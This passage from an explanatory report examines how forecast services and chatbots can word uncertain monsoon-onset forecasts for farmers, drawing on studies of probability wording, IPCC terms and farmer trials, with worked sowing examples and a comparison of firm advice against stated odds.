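Participants also had little money at stake. Li and Steyvers paid them $1.25 plus a bonus of one cent per correct judgement, up to 50 cents. Kim and colleagues paid a flat $5, regardless of accuracy. People with an income at risk might check advice more carefully, or they might follow a doubtful answer because waiting could also lose them money. The quizzes cannot show which response is more common.

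Most of the participants were online workers in the United States who could read English and search the web. When Kim and colleagues gave people no AI answers, 93% of their responses drew on an internet search. Many farmers have no comparable source, and most surveyed FarmerChat users had never had digital farming advice before. When a chatbot expresses uncertainty, an American can check a medical website, but a farmer may have only her own judgement, which could be better or worse than the chatbot's. She does have the advantage of local knowledge, whereas most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants knew little about the subjects of their questions.

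Participants in these experiments usually chose between a few options, but a farmer can follow advice partly, by planting half a field or buying one bag of fertiliser instead of three. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most of the common measures of reliance count an answer as either accepted or rejected. Only one of the measures they review, the weight of advice, can capture a partial change, such as when someone moves their estimate towards the AI system's figure.

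Repeated use could also change the effect of hedges. Kim and colleagues' participants saw four hedged answers in a single sitting. A farmer who hears "I'm not sure" all season might stop noticing it, or might stop using the service, as the fall in willingness to use the system suggests. The fertiliser trial in northern Nigeria will be closer to real conditions because its households farm for a living, but it will test how they respond to uncertain harvests and prices rather than to hedged answers from a chatbot.

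## How to word an uncertain forecast for people whose income depends on it

Suppose that on 7 June a forecasting system gives a 20% chance that lasting rain will begin next week, a 45% chance that it will begin the week after, and a 35% chance that it will begin later. A farmer has to decide whether to sow in time for next week. If lasting rain comes then, she gains 30 from the longer season, and if it doesn't, she loses seed worth 20. Her decision threshold, the chance of rain above which she gains on average by sowing, is 40%. At 20%, she would lose 10 on average, so she should wait. Her cousin has the same possible gain but sows seed saved from his last crop, worth only 4. His threshold is about 12%, so he would gain 2.8 on average by sowing.

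Even if these odds are sound, poor wording can lead either of them to the wrong choice. Most research on wording was done with city dwellers and students, and the studies with farmers are recent.

### What the percentage refers to

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens for *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005). They asked whether "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Forecasters mean the last. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and most of the others there thought the figure referred to time. *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (University of Washington, 2009) describes the same confusion in the United States.

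Someone who thinks the percentage refers to time or area believes that rain is certain. This misreading made little difference to when people would take an umbrella. On average, people in all three groups would take one at a 51% to 56% chance of rain. It could matter much more to a farmer who reads a 20% chance of lasting rain next week as lasting rain arriving in a fifth of her district, and then mistakes the first shower for its arrival.

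Some of the confusion may have come from the brief answer options. In an earlier study of 79 people in Oregon, mostly students, the options were longer, and only 3% chose time and 3% chose area. However, 56% thought the figure was the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, when it was the chance at any one point. A farmer who makes that mistake will underestimate the chance of rain on her own land, especially if the forecast covers a large area.

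Years of seeing percentage forecasts did not reliably teach people what the percentages meant. Dutch forecasts had given the chance of rain as a percentage since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam misread it. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating what the percentage counts, for example that it rains after three out of ten forecasts like this one. They did not test whether that wording works better.

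### "Likely" and "unlikely"

A forecast can use words instead of percentages, but people disagree about what words such as "very likely" mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, therefore gives its probability words fixed definitions. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of these definitions with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the intended probability. One group could look up the definitions in a separate table, while the other saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

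| Word | IPCC definition | Estimates that fitted it, numbers in a separate table | Estimates that fitted it, numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people read the probability words as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding numbers made people's readings of the words more alike across languages, which is useful to a service that translates its forecasts. The result also suggests that putting the chances in the sentence works better than printing them in a corner of a map, as the southern African forum did in 2024.

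Even with the numbers beside the words, about 60% of the estimates did not fit the definitions. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that people's own views of the climate may have affected their answers. Farmers have their own expectations of the monsoon, which could easily affect how they read a forecast.

A weather service could also choose definitions that match ordinary usage. Budescu and other researchers derived new ranges from what Americans said the words meant. About 40% of estimates in the Australian and British samples fell within these ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

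In the June example, "unlikely next week" is accurate, although a reader may take it to mean close to even odds. "Likely the week after" would be wrong, since the chance for that week is 45%, which is less than even. "Most likely the week after" is true, because no other week has a higher chance, but a farmer could easily read it as "likely".

### Frequencies and date ranges

A frequency such as "7 years in 10" has no clear advantage over a percentage when people already know what the number refers to. In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, students who saw the number of days in 100 that would freeze did about as well as those who saw the percent chance. Farmers in the Indian focus groups found a percentage easier to understand when the message gave both.

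Frequencies help mainly by saying what is being counted, and they can mislead when they don't. A few people in Gigerenzer and colleagues' survey thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected it. The June odds work well as years out of 20, with lasting rain beginning next week in four of them, the week after in nine and later in seven. A farmer could lay these out with 20 beans. The message should say "years with the same signs as this one", or she may think the numbers describe the past 20 years.

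Farmers plan by the calendar, so a date range is easy to use. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes onset forecasts with a nine-day range, like the one in the Telangana trial. But a range doesn't show which dates within it are more likely, or how likely onset is to fall outside it. In the example, "8 to 21 June" covers both weeks and has a 65% chance of being right. If the farmer takes it as certain and thinks the two weeks equally likely, she will put the chance of onset next week at 50%. That is above her threshold, so she will sow and lose 10 on average.

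### What the coffee farmers heard

The most relevant field evidence comes from a forecast service for coffee farmers in Karnataka. Its designers at PxD first asked farmers and extension officers which tasks depended on the weather, then used the answers to choose which rainfall amounts to forecast. In July, for example, up to 2.5 inches of rain over five days suits pest control, so when forecasters expected more than that, the service told farmers the chance of exceeding 2.5 inches.

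In randomly chosen villages, farmers heard the chance of rain as well as the expected amount. PxD reports that they were more likely than farmers who heard only the amount to make the service their main source of forecasts. They also trusted its accuracy more and had expectations closer to the forecast. PxD's summary gives no figures for these differences, but the result is evidence against the common assumption that farmers will ignore a forecast that includes uncertainty.

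Farmers can use odds they cannot explain. In a test before the Karnataka games, 40% of the comparison group answered the probability questions correctly, and only 16% correctly interpreted a weather forecast, according to Surendra and colleagues. The training video raised the second figure by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. Yet farmers in the games picked the better market nearly nine times out of ten. A service should therefore test both whether people can define the terms in a message and whether they make good choices with it.

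These studies provide little evidence about people with limited schooling. About 97% of the farmers in the games could read, and 41% had completed higher secondary school. The IPCC survey was in writing. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, an overview of research reviews on explaining risk, found that most of the reviews were about health and that the studies came disproportionately from North America and Europe. Subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe learned to make better bets on a roulette wheel, but they could see the odds on the wheel and did not have to work them out from a sentence.

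### One forecast as a text, a call and a chatbot answer

A text message has room for the June odds and little else:

> Chance that lasting rain begins: 8-14 June 20% (20 in 100), 15-21 June 45%, after 21 June 35%. Early showers may not last.

This message takes 122 characters. A single text holds 160 in the Latin alphabet but only 70 in Hindi's script, so a Hindi version of the same length would need two. WMO's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* notes that text forecasts have little space for uncertainty and that readers do not absorb every word. The message includes all three chances, and the farmer can keep it and show it to a neighbour. But it leaves out what counts as lasting rain, how the odds compare with a usual year and what they imply for her seed. If she cannot read, someone else has to pass it on to her and may leave out the numbers.

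A recorded call reaches people who cannot read:

> Lasting rain will probably not begin next week. Lasting rain means rain without a long dry gap in the month that follows. In 20 years with the same signs as this one, lasting rain would begin next week in 4 of them, the week after in 9, and later in 7. If you could not afford to replace your seed, waiting is safer. You can press 1 to hear this again.

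The call pairs a word with numbers, explains the event and states who the advice is for. But the farmer has to remember three numbers, and she may hang up before the advice. PxD's *Precision Forecasting* (2025) reports that 77% of the coffee farmers surveyed said they had listened to the whole message. If the advice came first, many of those who hung up early would hear it without the odds.

Calls also cost more than messages. Odisha's voice service cost just under $0.20 per farmer per year once it reached five million farmers, the Innovation Commission reports, while sending the 2025 forecasts by text and WhatsApp cost less than half a cent per farmer. The voice service covered a full year of farming advice, so the gap for a forecast alone would be smaller.

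A chatbot can ask the farmer about her seed before it answers. If she says she bought it and would have to borrow to replace it, the answer could be:

> I would wait before sowing. The forecast gives a 20% chance that lasting rain begins next week and a 45% chance that it begins the week after. If you sow now, you could lose your seed in about four out of five years like this one. Preparing your field now makes more sense, because there is a 65% chance that lasting rain begins by 21 June. The forecast covers a large area and changes weekly, so I would check it again before sowing.

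This answer applies the odds to two decisions, whether to prepare the field and whether to sow now. Suppose preparing the field costs 10 and brings in 30 if lasting rain begins by 21 June. At a 65% chance of that rain, preparing earns 9.5 on average after the cost, even though sowing now would lose money. Her cousin would get different sowing advice based on the same forecast.

The chatbot's answer is private, unlike the text and the call, so neighbours cannot easily compare answers and notice an error. It also depends on the chatbot copying the forecast correctly. The 20% describes the rain, and the chatbot should pass it on unchanged. Any uncertainty in its advice, for instance about whether the seed would survive a dry spell, needs a separate sentence. If the answer is only "I'm not sure", the farmer cannot tell whether the forecast or the advice is uncertain.

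### What to add, and what it costs

Stating the usual chance shows the farmer what the forecast adds. Suppose that in years when the rain has not begun by 7 June, it begins the following week 45% of the time. With a 45% chance, sowing would earn her 2.5 on average, so a forecast of 20% is a reason to change her plan. The usual chance has to come from years in which the rain had not yet begun by that date, because she can already see that it has not begun this year. None of the wording studies above tested including this figure, so the case for it rests on this reasoning. Including it would also double the number of percentages in the message from three to six. "Less likely than usual" is shorter but leaves out how much less likely.

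Farmers also want to know how often a forecast is right, according to University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. But a single accuracy figure does not suit a forecast given as a probability, because a 20% forecast is not wrong when the rain comes. A better statement would be "when we have said 20%, lasting rain has begun about one time in five". The service needs a long record to support this claim, because even if its odds were sound, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from five to 15 onsets in 50 such forecasts. An impressive accuracy figure can also make an error more damaging to trust. After the coffee service claimed 92% accuracy, even one error gave a new user good reason to doubt it.

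Before the season begins, a service can describe what a forecast error will look like, so that farmers recognise one when it happens. In its welcome call, the coffee service told farmers who would hear the odds that an 80% chance of rain left a small chance of none. These farmers still answered fewer calls after a false alarm, and the drop was about as large as for farmers who heard only rainfall amounts. A general warning months earlier therefore seems to do little. A more concrete one might work better, such as "If we say 20% five times this year, expect the rain to come in one of those weeks." Nobody tested that wording in Karnataka, and it could put some farmers off before they hear any forecasts. Repeating it in extra calls would be even riskier, since the extra calls about probability made farmers answer less often.

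Asking about stakes helps most when people's thresholds fall on both sides of the forecast. In the example, asking "Would you have to buy seed again?" is enough to distinguish the farmer from her cousin. A recorded call could ask this and have callers press one of two buttons to answer. The milk seller in the Kenyan business trial is an example of what can happen without such questions, but one conversation is weak evidence that asking them would have raised profits. Each question also takes time. If 10% of callers hung up at each one, a call with three questions would lose 27% of them before giving any advice.

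Finally, a service can explain openly what happened when a forecast appears to have been wrong. If lasting rain began next week, it could write, "We gave this a 20% chance, and forecasts like that should come true about one time in five." If the forecast failed because of a mistake, like the one that left a source of water out of the Yakima estimate, the service should say so and explain what it has changed. This gives farmers the information they need to decide how much less to trust the service, but the studies described here did not test whether it restores any trust.

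The report would also remind some people of an error they had missed. After a false alarm, many of the people it is meant for will not answer the phone, so a text or radio broadcast may reach them better. A service that reports only its errors, or only its successes, will give a misleading picture of its accuracy. It could avoid this by committing before the season to publish every forecast with its outcome, which would also make it harder for officials to hide an embarrassing one.

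### Firm advice or honest odds

The best argument for a simple instruction is that more people may follow it. Suppose 80 of 100 farmers bought their seed, like the farmer in the example, and 20 saved it, like her cousin. Without a message, all of them would sow next week. For the table, we assume that 80% would follow an instruction, but only half would use the odds and the rest would ignore them.

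| Message | Farmers with bought seed who wait | Farmers with saved seed who wait | Total average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not sow next week" | 64 | 16 | 595 |
| The odds alone | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| Advice for those who bought seed, with the reason and the odds, if 80% use it | 64 | 0 | 640 |

The group earns almost 50% more with the instruction than with the odds alone. An official who knew these numbers and cared only about average income would be right to prefer the instruction, even though each of the 16 farmers with saved seed would lose 2.8. The theorem that favours full odds does not apply here, because it assumes that everyone uses the odds.

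There is also evidence that advice helps farmers. The Innovation Commission reports that a weather-based pest alert in Bangladesh led potato farmers to spend 8% more on fertiliser and raised their yields by 7%. The commission does not describe comparing the alert with a forecast that gives the odds, so this result cannot show which is better.

The main reason to give farmers the odds is that farmers differ, and a single instruction ignores those differences. The coffee farmers' reaction to false alarms gives little support for the idea that stating the odds honestly also protects trust. But farmers who remember the odds can use them to judge the service fairly afterwards.

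A service can give firm advice honestly even when the forecast is uncertain. If there is a 20% chance that lasting rain will begin next week, "wait before sowing" is sound advice for most farmers, but "lasting rain will not begin next week" is false certainty. A service that made that claim in five such weeks would have a 67% chance of being wrong at least once. An official who prefers the false version because more people would act on it is deciding for farmers what they may know about their own risk, and leaves them to bear the loss when the prediction fails.

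A recommendation with its reason and its odds can avoid this conflict if most recipients have thresholds on the same side of the forecast chance. The message must also say whom it is for, so that people like the cousin can see that it does not apply to them, and be short enough that people still follow it. In the example, the combined message brings in more income than the bare instruction as long as at least 75% of farmers use it. If thresholds are spread widely around the forecast chance, no single recommendation will suit most people, and the service should give the odds with separate advice for different situations.

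The coffee service has run something close to the experiment needed. In 298 villages, it randomly assigned farmers to hear the odds of rain alone, the odds with advice, the expected amount alone, or the amount with advice. One message gave a 70% chance of rain, said that there "might be sufficient soil moisture" for fertiliser, and recommended doses if there was. This message gave a recommendation along with its reason and the odds, but it listed six doses, which is a lot to remember from a phone call. Surendra and colleagues leave the comparison of these groups to a companion paper. The results that PxD has summarised compare odds with amounts and do not show what the advice added.

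AI developers' public guidelines also allow firm advice but not false certainty. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be calibrated and open about how confident they are, and not to persuade people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec advised models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. By OpenAI's standard, a chatbot should give the 20% chance in June, because the cousin would act on it. If the chance were 2%, neither farmer should sow, so the chatbot could just say "wait".

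These guidelines would rule out exaggerating the forecast to get more farmers to wait, even if that raised average income. But they apply to the companies' own models, not to a government that writes its own text messages. They are also hard to put into practice, because models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. Stating the chance of rain is easier, because a chatbot can repeat odds that forecasters have already checked against past seasons.
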